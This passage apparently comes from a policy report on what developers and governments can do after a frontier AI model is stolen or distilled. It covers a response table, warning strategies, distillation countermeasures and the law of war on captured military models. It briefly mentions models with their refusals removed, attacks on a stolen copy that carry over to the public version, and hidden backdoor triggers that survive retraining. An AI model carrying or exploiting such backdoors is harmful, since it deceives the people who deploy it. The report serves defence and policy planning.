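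The next steps depend on what testing has shown about the model.

| Finding | What to do | Whom to warn first |
|---|---|---|
| Much better at hacking than any open model | Use the original to find and fix flaws before the thief exploits them | The national cyber agency and the maintainers of widely used software |
| Much better at biology once its refusals are gone | Tighten checks on orders for dangerous materials | Government health and security bodies, and the suppliers |
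| Attacks found on the copy work on the public version | Retrain the public version and limit what its agents may do | Business customers and other developers with similar models |
| No better than current open models | Watch for improved copies and for attacks on the public version | The authorities, but with less urgency |
| Possible tampering or a hidden trigger | Keep the copy out of important work | Anyone who has adopted it or plans to |

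The window W determines how quickly defenders must act. If a stolen model has a four-month advantage, most of a year-long patching programme will happen after that advantage has gone, though it will still help against the open models that follow. A developer should therefore give defenders access to a dangerous new model before any theft, as Anthropic did with its partners for Mythos Preview. It may also want a list of contacts ready, because taking two weeks to find the right official would use up a noticeable part of the window.

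A public warning alerts criminals that the copy exists and may lead them to search for it. A private warning to the government, other developers and the maintainers of exposed software gives most of the benefit with less of that risk. Once anyone can download the copy, there is little reason to keep the warning private.

Distillation calls for different measures because the developer can still interrupt it. The three American agencies recommended looking for unusual accounts and volumes of requests, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. The Next Web objects to changing the answers because a company that suspects the wrong customer would give worse answers to someone who has no way of knowing. That could be dangerous if the customer uses them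 for medical or security work, and blocking the account would at least tell the customer that something is wrong.

### The law on captured military models

A government may also capture an enemy's model from a drone or a military server. The military law scholar Samuel White argues in *From War Booty to War Learning* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that existing law mostly permits a state to use such a model. Armies may generally seize enemy military property, and Article 53 of the 1907 Hague Regulations covers movable state property that can support military operations. White sees little reason to treat software differently from a captured radar, which a state may take apart and copy.

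These rules apply in armed conflict and distinguish military property from protected private property. They don't authorise a state to steal weights from a foreign company in peacetime. White doesn't discuss a commercial model that an enemy army has bought or adapted, which may be hard to classify as either kind of property.

White is mainly concerned with what happens after the capture. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the Protocol to check whether a new weapon would break international law. A captor that substantially retrains a model may have created a new weapon that needs its own review, and the enemy's earlier review would be of little use. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, although its armed forces review weapons under their own rules.

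Such a review depends on knowing how the weapon behaves. For a captured model, this means testing the retrained version in the system that will use it, because a backdoor trigger may still work after retraining and the original scaffold may not have been captured with the model.
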